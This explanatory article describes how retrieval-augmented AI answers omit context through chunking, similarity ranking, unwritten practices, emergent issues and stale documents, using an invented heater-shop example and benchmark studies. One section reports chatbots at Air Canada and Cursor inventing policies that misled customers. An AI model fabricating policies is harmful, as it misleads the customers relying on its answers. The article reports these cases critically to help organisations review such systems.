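# What retrieval-based AI answers leave out, and how organisations can review them

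## How a retrieval-based answer is made and where context is lost

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search step has fetched from a document collection. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. Organisations use it for staff help desks, customer-service chatbots and search over internal files. When a policy changes, they can update the answers by replacing the document, without retraining the model.

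The reader of a retrieval-based answer sees a few fluent sentences and perhaps some citations. The screen does not show which documents the search did not return, or what people in the organisation know but never wrote down. The reader can therefore easily miss an omission, meaning information they needed that the answer does not contain.

In an invented example, a customer asks the assistant on a shop's website whether she may return a heater she bought 40 days ago. The returns policy in the shop's document collection sets a limit of 30 days. Real shops are using language models to answer this kind of question. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings have begun rolling out generative assistants in Australia, and singles out refunds and returns as an area where a misleading answer can break consumer law.

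### From documents to an answer

Most of the work happens before a customer asks a question. Software converts the shop's web pages, PDFs and tables into plain text, ideally keeping headings and dates as labels. It then cuts the text into passages, called chunks. OpenAI's *vector stores* reference lists a default of 800 tokens per passage, or roughly 600 English words, with 400 tokens shared between neighbouring passages so that a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context.

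Context can be lost as soon as documents are cut into passages. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system of the type companies run and studied its mistakes. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system gave a vague reply about location and climate. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", because the name appeared in an earlier passage, so the search scored it low.

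Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together, so a search can match a question to a passage even when they share few or no keywords, as OpenAI notes. The passages and their vectors go into a searchable index.

When the customer's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the system compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and it drops as they diverge. The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where the designer sets k. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*,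 call this step the primary decision-making component of a RAG system, since it determines which parts of the collection the model can use. Because the score measures resemblance, the system can leave out a passage that is decisive for the question but resembles it very little.

Working systems add further steps. For example, the file-search tool in OpenAI's older Assistants interface rewrites the question to suit the search, splits a complex question into several, searches by both meaning and keyword, and reorders the results before passing at most 20 passages (by default) to the model. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off in raising that number. More passages make it more likely that the needed one is included, but they also bring in irrelevant text, which can mislead the model or leave the useful sentence in the middle of a long prompt,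 where models tend to overlook it.

Finally, the system puts the question and the chosen passages in a prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them, often with citations. In the heater example, the top passage is the 30-day rule. The assistant replies that the returns policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase and that the customer is outside that period because she bought her heater 40 days ago.

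### Agents that search more than once

In the process above, the designer fixes the order of the steps. In newer systems, called agents, the model decides while it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes an agent for company documents. It can try up to five wordings of a query in one search call, look for a phrase inside a single file, and open the file to read the text around the phrase. It can repeat these steps for up to 15 rounds before it has to answer.

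The extra searching helps a good deal. On BRIGHT, a set of hard questions from StackExchange forums, the agent scored 49.6% on a measure of whether the top-ranked document is the right one, compared with 27.8% for the best conventional embedding search. Microsoft's own search engine, used once, scored 8.4%, but it trades quality for speed and scale, so 27.8% is the fairer comparison. On questions about long financial filings, the agent answered 92% correctly, close to the 94% that a model reached when given the right page. The agent also processed more text, about 52,000 tokens per question on BRIGHT compared with 20,000 for a single search.

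Agents can also search more than one system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes turning a user's question into a database query or a graph lookup as well as a text search. The shop's agent could look up the purchase in the sales records, find that the customer holds a trade account, and then search the warranty files. However, it cannot find a document that nobody wrote. Tang and colleagues write that an agent chooses what to retrieve "but never what exists to be retrieved". In the systems they examined, people had assembled the collection beforehand and the agent did not alter it.

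### Four customers, four lost facts

Suppose the assistant gives its reply about the 30-day limit to four people, each of whom bought a heater 40 days ago.

For years, the shop's managers have given trade customers 60 days to return goods. New staff hear about this from colleagues, but nobody has written it down. It is an example of unwritten context, which means the facts, exceptions and practices that people in an organisation know but no indexed document states. Better search would not find the 60-day allowance, so a plumber with a trade account would still keep a heater that the shop would have taken back.

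Another customer owns a heater with a dangerous thermostat. A technician found the fault on Monday, and when the customer asks on Tuesday, no document in the collection mentions it. The fault is an emergent issue, meaning a problem or change that arose after the indexed documents were written. She reads in the reply, which would have been good enough last week, that she has missed the refund period, and she plugs the heater back in. This gap will probably close once the shop issues a notice and someone adds it to the index, but the one in the plumber's case may stay open indefinitely.

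The next customer's heater has stopped working. Under a warranty document in the index, the shop refunds heaters that fail within a year. But he asked about a "return", so passages on returns filled the list, and the warranty text, which refers to defective appliances, ranked too low to reach the model. Leung and colleagues record similar losses. One question was about the financing of two companies, but every top-ranked passage dealt with only one of them. In another case, the search found a passage giving the length of a defendant's prison sentence, but the reordering step put it below the cut-off, so the system replied that the context provided did not mention the sentence.

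The last customer has never opened the box. The passage with the 30-day rule also offers store credit until day 45 for goods in unopened boxes. The search retrieved the sentence about store credit and the model received it, but the model left it out of the answer.

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) name some of these failures in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, which draws on three systems they built for research, teaching and biomedicine. Their list includes answers that rank too low to reach the model, like the warranty exception, and incomplete answers that omit information the model was given, like the store credit. It also includes missing content, where the documents do not contain the answer and the system should reply that it does not know.

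Abstention is a poor remedy for the plumber and the owner of the faulty heater, because the documents appear to answer their question. The 30-day passage is clear and on topic, and researchers would probably count it as sufficient context, meaning enough to give a plausible, definite answer. Nothing in it would prompt the system to abstain. Error studies can also leave out such cases. Leung and colleagues list 16 types of error within the system but exclude faults in the documents themselves, so their counts would include neither the trade allowance nor the thermostat.

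### Faithful, true and complete

People use "accurate" to mean several different things, and the heater example shows why each needs its own word. An answer is faithful if the retrieved passages support every statement in it, even if the answer is false or incomplete. An answer is true if it matches the facts, and complete if it contains every fact that would change what a reasonable reader does next. The table applies these three tests to four replies the assistant might give the plumber.

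| Reply to the plumber | Faithful | True | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy allows refunds within 30 days, and you are outside that period. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shop will not refund your heater. | Yes | No | No |
| Trade customers have 60 days, so you can return it. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only loyalty-card holders can get refunds. | No | No | No |

The top row shows the reply he actually received. Each of its statements is true and has a source, but it still left him with a heater he could have returned. The blunter reply below it follows naturally from the passage but misstates the shop's practice. The only reply that would have helped him includes the 60-day allowance, which is in none of the passages, so a checker that compares answers with passages would reject it as unfaithful.

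The three tests also require different knowledge. A checker can judge faithfulness from the answer and the passages alone, so software can do much of this checking. Judging truth requires knowing what the shop actually does. Judging completeness also requires knowing the reader's situation, because the store credit matters to the customer with the unopened box but is no use to someone who has been running the heater for a month. A complete answer does not have to list every clause in the shop's policies, but it must include anything that would change what this person does next, or a question that would reveal it.

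Faithfulness scores can improve when a system leaves more out. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested models on long texts with instructions not to make anything up. ChatGPT-5-mini scored near-perfectly on faithfulness in the same conditions where it completely failed to extract facts from the text. Its high scores probably came from refusing to answer, and the paper recommends judging faithfulness only alongside a measure of how many of the available facts a model reports.

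### Omission and fabrication

A fabrication is a statement in the answer that no source supports, such as the loyalty-card rule in the table. The 60-day reply is strictly also a fabrication if the model produces it without a source, even though it is correct.

Fabrications have drawn most of the public attention. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts two well-known ones. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a discount afterwards. No such policy existed, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$812. In 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and a co-founder had to publicly deny it.

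Both errors were in statements that a reader could check. Anyone who looked for the one-device rule in Cursor's documents would not have found it. An omission gives the reader no statement to check, so a reviewer who compares each sentence of the heater reply with its citation will find nothing wrong.

Fabrication may also be the smaller problem in systems that work from retrieved text. Among 832 wrong answers on one English test set, Leung and colleagues attributed 34 mainly to fabrication, 229 to missed retrieval and 207 to splitting that separated passages from their context. These figures are rough because an LLM judge (a language model used to check another model's output) assigned the labels, and it agreed with human experts on the type of error only about 40% of the time. The gap is wide enough that fabrication is probably still the least common of the three in this system, but a different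 collection could produce a different mix of errors.

### Accurate sentences, wrong action

Medical answers can stay close to their sources and still mislead. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, two services that write answers from web pages, about 13 diagnoses that doctors dispute. Both services mentioned the controversy every time when the query was only the condition's name. When the query asked for symptoms, AI Overviews mentioned it in 56% of cases and Perplexity in 69%. The other answers listed symptoms as if the diagnosis were settled, although the original sources discussed the dispute.

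The same researchers asked Google and Perplexity about complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave any figure for how rare the complications were. The data date from late 2024 and both services have changed since, so the percentages don't show how they perform today. In one case, a service reported, with a citation, that many patients choose a double mastectomy to avoid the return of cancer. It left out the point on the cited page that mattered most to someone deciding on surgery, which was that the operation has no preventive advantage over less invasive surgery except for high-risk patients with certain mutations.

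In a similar later case, Google withdrew some of its health summaries in January 2026 after a Guardian investigation. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, a search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned many numbers with no allowance for age, sex or ethnicity. Experts warned that people with serious liver disease could conclude they were healthy.

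Businesses face this problem whenever they apply a general rule to a particular customer. Mondaq's legal commentary *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still apply it wrongly to the person asking. The organisation may then have to investigate and correct the error. The shop could have to do this for all four of its heater customers.

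Whether an answer causes harm depends partly on what people do with it. Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that the reader should have rejected, corrected or supplemented, as the plumber does when he puts the heater back in his van. Human review means that a person checks answers before anyone acts on them, or checks a sample afterwards. In the plumber's case, review would catch the problem only if the reviewer already knew about the 60 days.

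## Knowledge that was never written where the system can read it

The 60-day allowance that the plumber never heard about is one example of context that the assistant cannot read. Some of this context is know-how that people struggle to put into words. Some could be stated in one sentence, but nobody has written it down. The rest is recorded in a system that the assistant does not search.

These cases need different remedies. Connecting another system to the assistant helps only with facts that are recorded somewhere. If a fact exists only in people's heads, someone has to write it down before the assistant can use it, and it may never be possible to document know-how fully.

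### Know-how that resists words

A technician at the heater shop may hear that a fan is about to fail and still be unable to tell a trainee what to listen for. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

Scientists also rely on unwritten knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement that a Moscow group had reported and that Western laboratories failed to repeat for about 20 years. The group hung a sapphire crystal in a loop of thread, set it vibrating and timed how long the vibration took to die away. The hard part was hanging the crystal so that almost no energy leaked into the thread. A team in Glasgow succeeded in June 1999, after a member of the Moscow group had twice spent a week working in their laboratory. Collins attributes at least part of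 the delay to tacit knowledge that was missing from the written reports.

Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, two management scholars, made the best-known case that companies can turn such knowledge into documents and designs. One of their examples, from a 1995 book, was a home bread-making machine. By their account, the developers captured a master baker's skill in the machine and its manual. *The bread-making machine* (2007) reports a test of that account, in which researchers made bread with and without the machine. It concludes that the machine copies only a few of the baker's actions and succeeds because the people around it supply the rest. A written procedure may depend on its readers in the same way. For example, the shop's checklist for fans is of little use to a trainee who has never heard a healthy fan.

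Language models can now recover some know-how from records of what experts did. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 maths-tutoring exchanges, each containing a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. The model wrote a guide to the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers trained some novices on this guide and others on one that an earlier team had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors. On a ten-point scale, novices trained on the model's guide came about half a point closer to the experts than those trained on the interview guide.

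Most of that gain came from replies that sounded more caring. The two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness. The method also needs recorded examples of the expert at work, but the technician repairs the heater and leaves no record of the listening.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

The 60-day allowance is much easier to write down than the sound of a fan, since any manager could type it in a few seconds. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins describes such knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping it secret, or it may not occur to them that anyone else needs it. In his sapphire study, Collins called the second problem mismatched salience, where the person who knows does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer does not know what to ask.

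To a newcomer, an unrecorded fact and a real skill feel much the same, because people learn both by spending time with those who have them. The assistant has only the documents, and it can't work out from them that this shop gives trade customers extra time, because another shop with the same documents might give them none.

This knowledge can be easier to capture than the term "tacit knowledge" suggests. If someone asked the managers what they do for trade customers, they would probably mention the 60 days right away, but nobody has a reason to ask until an answer goes wrong.

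### Facts on record in another system

A fact can also be written down somewhere the system doesn't search. For example, a manager might agree in an online chat to let one customer return her heater after a holiday. If the assistant searches the policy documents but not the chat logs, it will tell her that she is too late.

Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, measured a gap of this kind in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The index held 508,714 passages, all from the sections in which 5,210 companies describe their business risks. Some test questions asked about a person's role at a company and about the company's subsidiaries, information that appears in separate filings and exhibits. The surname of the person in the hardest question appeared in none of the 5,210 sections. Of 151 subsidiary names, only one appeared in its parent company's section.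 "Retrieval can only return text that exists," Amin writes, so better ranking would not have helped.

An ordinary passage search answered 3 of the 20 questions correctly on all three attempts. A system that first looked up people and companies in a graph built from the other filings answered 16. Missing facts explain only part of the difference, because the passage search also had trouble matching passages to companies. The graph supplied the missing facts by connecting the records that held them.

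### A test with the company's systems open

If facts were missing only because they sit in the wrong system, giving the assistant access to every system would solve the problem. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Era by Eon*, using models available in September 2026. Their benchmark questions are about a fictional company, and the answers depend on what they call hidden knowledge. A hidden fact does not appear in any question or document, and the record that seems to hold the answer shows something else. A careful agent could still infer the fact from other data in the company's systems.

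The company was a financial-technology firm with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents. Agents could read all of this through simulated versions of business software, including Salesforce for contracts and sales, Zendesk for support requests and Gong for sales call recordings. Code generated the company, planted the clues and computed the correct answers without a language model.

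The researchers tested 12 agents. Each combined one of six language models with one of two agent programs, one of which also let the model write and run code. Each agent tried eight questions three times, for 24 runs per agent and 288 in total. A run counted as correct only if every part of the answer was right. Declining to answer counted as a failure, since every question had an answer.

### Working out the service credit

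In one question, the agent has to work out what service credit a customer called Dovewood Analytics is "actually owed" on its current contract. A service credit is a discount for a customer whose supplier did not deliver the promised service. The agent has to give the percentage, the first month of the credit and the number of months through the end of the contract.

This customer's only contract in Salesforce runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024, and its service-credit field shows 0. An agent that checks only this record will reply that the company owes nothing, which matches the record but is false.

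At the end of a call on 22 August 2024, a salesperson promises a customer five percentage points off for every calendar month of the term in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket. She caps the credit at 15 points and starts it from the first such month. She says the offer is not yet in the contract paperwork.

To apply the rule, the agent has to turn to Zendesk. Dovewood opened eleven tickets, four of them urgent. The first urgent one dates from December 2023 and the others from March, May and September 2024. That makes four separate months, so the credit is

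min(5 × 4, 15) = min(20, 15) = 15%.

The correct answer is 15% for 10 months from December 2023, counting that month and the nine from January to September 2024.

None of the company's systems holds the 15% figure. The agent must find one remark among the customer's 23 calls, see that it changes what the contract field appears to show, and combine it with records from two other systems. Because of the cap, an agent that found any three of the four urgent tickets would still get 15%. But if it missed the December ticket, it would get the starting month and the number of months wrong. The agents answered this question correctly in 10 of 36 runs.

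### Where the agents succeeded and failed

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, answering correctly in 18 of 24 runs when it couldn't run code and 15 when it could. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 13 right without code and 12 with it. The other four models got at most 6 right, with or without code.

Scores also varied widely from question to question:

| What the question asks | Where the evidence lies | Correct runs out of 36 |
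|---|---|---|
| Which contact has left a customer's company, and when | Remark on a call | 21 |
| Why a customer dropped a planned purchase | Remark on a call | 13 |
| What service credit a customer is due | Remark on a call | 10 |
| Which unfinished feature a lost deal was waiting for | Remark on a call | 10 |
| What a salesperson's committed sales total is today | Figures in an old report, which imply the rules | 12 |
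| Which of two conflicting deal amounts the forecast uses | A field that names the authoritative system | 7 |
| Which renewal offer a customer signed | Expiry dates on the offers | 1 |
| Which engineer has the most open planned work | The date when an old project stopped changing | 0 |

On the four questions where a person had stated the rule on a call, the strongest agent, Claude Fable 5.1 without code, got all 12 of its runs right, so it could find a single spoken remark in a large company's records and use it.

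The two questions at the bottom of the table, which require choosing among similar records, produced one correct answer in 72 runs. (The paper's abstract gives 84 runs, but two questions with 36 runs each make 72.) In the question about renewal offers, a customer had received three offers and signed one. Each offer stated the last day its price was valid, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. Nothing labelled that offer as the signed one, so the agent had to identify it from the dates.

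The agents built on the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made the fewest tool calls on these two questions, averaging 7 to 17 compared with 17 to 109 on the other six, and they never abstained. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that an agent reads the record the question points to, finds a plausible value and stops. They could not check this directly because their result files do not contain the agents' answers or individual tool calls.

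### The same models with the rules stated

The researchers also gave the models 27 questions whose rules appeared in the question or in a company document. One asked what percentage of customers in each size class had an urgent ticket still open. Answering it takes a lot of counting, but the agent does not have to discover what to count. The table compares the four strongest models on both sets of questions when they used the agent program that can run code.

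| Model | Rules stated (27 runs) | Hidden knowledge (24 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 (93%) | 15 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 (93%) | 6 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 (89%) | 12 (50%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 (81%) | 2 (8%) |

An organisation that tested these models only on questions with stated rules would have had little reason to choose one over another. Their results differed widely on questions that relied on hidden knowledge, where Claude Sonnet 5, which had tied for first on the stated rules, failed three quarters of its runs.

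With code, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 8 to 24 on the questions about stated rules but stayed about the same on those about hidden knowledge. A script can read thousands of records at once, but someone still has to specify which ones the company relies on.

The percentages in the table are rough. The hidden-knowledge scores come from only eight questions, so the two that almost no agent could answer lower every score by up to 25 percentage points.

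### How much weight the benchmark can bear

The researchers work at Eon, which built the benchmark. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes Era as a product that simulates 74 business applications, so Eon has a commercial interest in showing that agents need this kind of testing. Code computes the answers and does the grading, which leaves little room for bias in the scoring but more in the choice of questions.

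All the results come from one simulated company, generated once. With only 24 runs per agent, the best agent's 18 correct runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 55% to 88%. The planted remarks are also artificial, since each comes at the end of a call about something else. A real promise would probably come up in the middle of a conversation, in vaguer words, and a later email might change it.

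*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), an earlier paper on the same system, reports that the generated companies' average realism score, which compares them with statistics of real business data, rose from 61.8 to 97.0. But the developers used that scorecard to improve the generator, so a high score is weaker evidence than it would be on a fresh test.

A bigger gap is that nobody measured how well people do on the eight questions. Gruenbaum and colleagues believe the missing facts are the kind an employee learns in the first weeks, and they may be right. But a new employee with the same access and no colleague to ask might also pick the wrong renewal offer. The single success in 72 runs therefore shows that current agents almost always fail these questions, but not that a person reading the same records would do better.

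### A coding agent that did not know what to look for

An agent could make up for missing knowledge if it noticed the gap and asked someone. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*PRAXIS*, 2026) studied agents that write code for specialised software projects, and found a case where the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. They use "tacit knowledge" to mean the business rules and conventions that programmers pick up on a project and rarely write down. Most of these could be stated in a sentence, so they are more like the 60-day allowance than Polanyi's know-how.

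The task in that case was to write a function that sets up a RAG system. The project wraps every user's question in a fixed template before turning it into a vector, so the function must wrap the stored passages in the same template to make the vectors comparable. It must also register its language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program look for it. Neither requirement is written down in the code base.

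The researchers gave the agent the source code of everything the function depended on, along with a summary of what an agent had learned by exploring the project. The function it wrote ran without an error but failed every test. Its log contained no search for either requirement, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it suspected anything was missing.

This is a software example of what Collins calls mismatched salience. The agent had no cue that a rule was missing, so it had no reason to ask about it. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a general property of such agents, based on this case and other failures they examined. They do not report how often agents did notice that something was missing, so it is unknown how common the problem is.

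Extra material helped only modestly. The agent, the open-source program OpenHands running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of the tasks unaided. Supplying all the source code that the solutions depended on raised this by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Adding the summaries produced a relative gain of only 4.8%.

PRAXIS, the researchers' own system, lets the agent practise by rewriting existing functions from the project, comparing its versions' output with that of the originals, and turning the differences into notes about the project's rules. When the agent later opens related code, the system shows it the relevant notes without waiting for a search. The agent solved 32.1% of the tasks with PRAXIS, compared with 27.5% for the best rival. When the researchers had an embedding search select the notes instead, the score fell to 28.2%. A newer model, GPT-5.5, gained even more, going from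 16.0% to 42.8%.

Practice works here because the original functions provide a correct result to compare with. The heater shop has no such result. When the assistant turns the plumber away, no test fails, and the shop will not learn that the answer was wrong unless he complains to someone who knows about the 60 days.

### Whether wider access will end the problem

Some developers have a good argument that these gaps will shrink as assistants gain access to calls, chats and support tickets. Much of what staff once said in passing is now recorded or sent as a message, and the strongest agent in the Era test found every promise and explanation made on a call. Models are also improving quickly, so their failures on similar records may not last.

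Developers are already widening the range of material their systems use. *AquiLLM* (2026) describes a RAG system for research groups that accepts informal material as well as formal documents. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes recording the reasoning that comes up while employees work with their AI assistants. In its example, Alice's assistant finds the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier, although the two have never discussed it.

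The Era results only partly support this argument. The agents already had the access that the optimists want, but most of them still failed most of the time. Wider access also brings in more superseded drafts, abandoned projects and duplicate entries, and the agents did worst when they had to choose among records like these.

The benchmark also cannot test facts that are recorded nowhere. Its designers had to limit it to questions whose evidence the agents could read, because the agents could only have guessed at the others. A perfect score would therefore show that agents can find facts when the evidence is in a company's systems, but not that they can account for the 60-day allowance if managers only ever mention it aloud. As *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) points out about AI tools for software, information that the tools cannot reach cannot affect their results.

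It is hard to measure how much knowledge was never written down, but it probably includes a good deal of expert judgement. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) revisit an earlier survey in which physicists explained why they would ignore a certain paper on gravitational waves. Although a professor had written it and one physicist praised its clear text and equations, the physicists dismissed it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and partly because its style seemed wrong. Collins and Thorne trace such judgements to years of mostly spoken discussion within a closed group, which language models cannot or do not currently access. They do not rule out that this will change. *Hivemind* claims to capture only the "residues" of tacit knowledge that surface when people work with an AI system.

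Some unwritten practices leave indirect evidence. Suppose the shop's sales records show refunds to trade customers 41, 48 and 57 days after purchase. An agent with access to those records could infer that the 30-day limit may not apply to the plumber. Three refunds would not show whether the shop has a rule or a manager who does favours for regular customers, or whether the limit is 60 days or 90. But the agent could tell him that the shop has made exceptions and that he should speak to a manager before taking the heater home.

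## New problems that the documents do not yet describe

The dangerous thermostat was an emergent issue because the customer asked about her heater before anyone had written about the fault. A new law or a supplier's sudden bankruptcy would also be an emergent issue.

Two other gaps can look the same to a customer. One is a stale document, which was once true and is now false. Suppose the shop extends its warranty from one year to two, for every heater already sold, but leaves the old warranty page in the index. A customer whose heater fails after 18 months may read that his cover has ended. The other gap is a fact that has never been in any document, such as the plumber's 60-day allowance, which has been true for years.

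| Gap | What the index holds | Where the repair starts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent issue (the thermostat) | Nothing about the fault | Someone notices the fault and writes a warning |
| Stale document (the one-year warranty) | A statement that used to be true | Someone removes, replaces or dates the old page |
| Unwritten practice (60 days for trade customers) | Nothing about the practice | Someone asks the managers |

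A single event can create two of these gaps. When the shop extends its warranty from one year to two, the new term is an emergent issue because no page describes it yet, and the page that gives the old term becomes stale. Publishing a new page closes the first gap, but the old page can keep misleading people until someone corrects or removes it.

### How many answers go out during the delay

Suppose 40 customers a day ask the assistant about the faulty heater. The shop takes 3 days to notice that their complaints have a common cause and 4 days to write and approve a notice. It then takes 1 day to re-index, which means running the job that adds the new text to the index. No search can find the notice until that job finishes, so the number of answers that go out without it is

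40 × (3 + 4 + 1) = 320.

A day saved at any stage spares 40 customers, but some days are much easier to save than others.

| Stage | Possible change | Days saved | Answers spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A person reads all complaints and returns every day | 1 | 40 |
| Writing | The shop publishes a two-sentence warning first and the full notice later | 3 | 120 |
| Re-indexing | The job runs as soon as someone publishes a document | About 1 | About 40 |

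Shortening the writing stage probably prevents the most incomplete answers for the effort. A warning to unplug the heater and call the shop takes minutes to write and can go out before anyone has settled the cause, the affected serial numbers or the refund terms. Running the indexing job on publication also takes little effort, since the shop sets it up once, but it saves at most one day. Noticing faults sooner takes someone's attention every day, even when there is no new fault.

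Questions about a new fault may also build up gradually. If 5 customers ask on the first day and the number rises by 10 each day, the eight days still bring 320 questions, but 195 of them arrive in the last three. Saving time at any stage removes days from the end of the delay, so the quick warning would spare 195 customers instead of 120.

### Whether assistants make new problems harder to notice

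Before the shop had an assistant, several customers with the same heater might have spoken to the same person at the counter, who by the third conversation might have suspected a fault and called the workshop. The assistant answers each customer separately. Some people therefore worry that assistants slow the discovery of new problems, because the colleagues and forum users who would have spotted a pattern no longer see the questions.

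People have moved some questions away from public forums. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to earlier research summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). The decline was concentrated among newer users. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Topics that had been rare before ChatGPT gained share.

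That last result is mildly reassuring, since a new bug is a rare topic when it first appears. But the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share grows, if the total shrinks enough. If the site had lost three quarters of its questions, for example, a share of 53.8% would mean 13.5 advanced questions for every 15 before. A new fault can also look basic at first, and people now take basic questions like "Why does my heater keep switching off?" to an assistant.

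Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, has not followed the same course. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no drop in requests for information there and ruled out any decline of more than 3.4%. These studies count and classify questions but do not measure how long a community takes to recognise a new problem, so they test only the first half of the worry.

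There is less evidence from inside organisations. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI and to rate their willingness to seek a colleague's help. AI lowered average willingness by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. For looking up information, the task closest to what a RAG system does, it was only 0.12 points and could easily have been chance. Giving the imagined assistant access to company knowledge made no significant difference.

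These are intentions in imagined situations, and people may behave differently at work. Chow and colleagues also describe a survey of service employees in China, in which those who worked more with AI sought less help from others. The survey covers actual jobs, but it can't show that AI caused the difference.

Assistants could well speed up discovery instead. Conversations at a counter are scattered across shifts and branches, and few people write them down. An assistant can log every question in one place with the time it arrived. At 40 questions a day, an alert that goes off after 20 similar questions would reach the shop in half a day. That would cut the noticing stage by two and a half days and spare 100 customers.

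This works only if someone acts on the alert and the questions mention the symptom. The woman with the faulty thermostat may have typed only that she wanted to return a heater after 40 days. A person at the counter would probably have asked her why, and the assistant could be set up to ask too. There seems to be no published comparison of how quickly counter staff and assistant logs reveal a new fault. An organisation that reads its logs daily may find new faults sooner than it would through counter staff, but if it never reads them, it has good reason to worry about losing those conversations at the counter.

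Staff can also keep some of the conversations they used to have with each other by using the assistant where colleagues can see it. In the imagined tasks with AI, Chow and colleagues found that willingness to seek help was about 0.31 points higher with a shared AI workspace than with a private one.

### Why a search may return the old version

Once the shop has indexed a new document, the search still has to find it. The search is likely to find a warning about thermostats, because no other document covers the subject. But it could return the old one-year warranty page instead of the new two-year page, because the two are nearly identical.

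Similarity search gives the new page no advantage over the old one. The question "How long is the warranty?" resembles both pages about equally, and the similarity score doesn't reflect which one is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions get nearly identical scores. *TEMPS* (2026) points out that the models that produce the vectors typically get their representations of meaning from language models that were not trained to distinguish between points in time.

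Re-indexing solves this only if the job deletes the old passages. If an employee uploads a file called "Warranty 2026" and leaves "Warranty 2024" in the folder, the index will hold both. Dates can then help the system choose, but the effective date, when a rule starts to apply, and the expiry date, when it stops, can both differ from the upload date. If the shop uploads new terms in December that start in January, a search that always prefers the newest file will give the wrong terms for the rest of December. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) notes that sorting by date can also push up recent documents that have little to do with the question.

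Organisations cannot always delete every old version either. France's standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and is 25% now, so someone checking a 2018 tax return needs the old text. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) put 209 questions about less familiar rules in past French tax law to 11 models. The models answered 2.7% correctly on average when the index held only current law, and 98.3% when it held many versions and an added step picked the one in force on the date in the question.

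The 2.7% is low largely because the researchers chose questions whose answers had disappeared from the current text. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that the models could read old law correctly once the system had used the date to choose the version.

### Filtering by date and weighting by date

A system can use dates to exclude documents altogether or only to lower their rank. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, favour ranking. Their method first finds passages by similarity, then scores each one again:

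score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × fit in time

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the question mentions a date. The fit in time is e^(−γz), where z is 0 for the candidate whose dates best match the question and close to 1 for the worst match. γ sets how steeply the fit falls as z increases.

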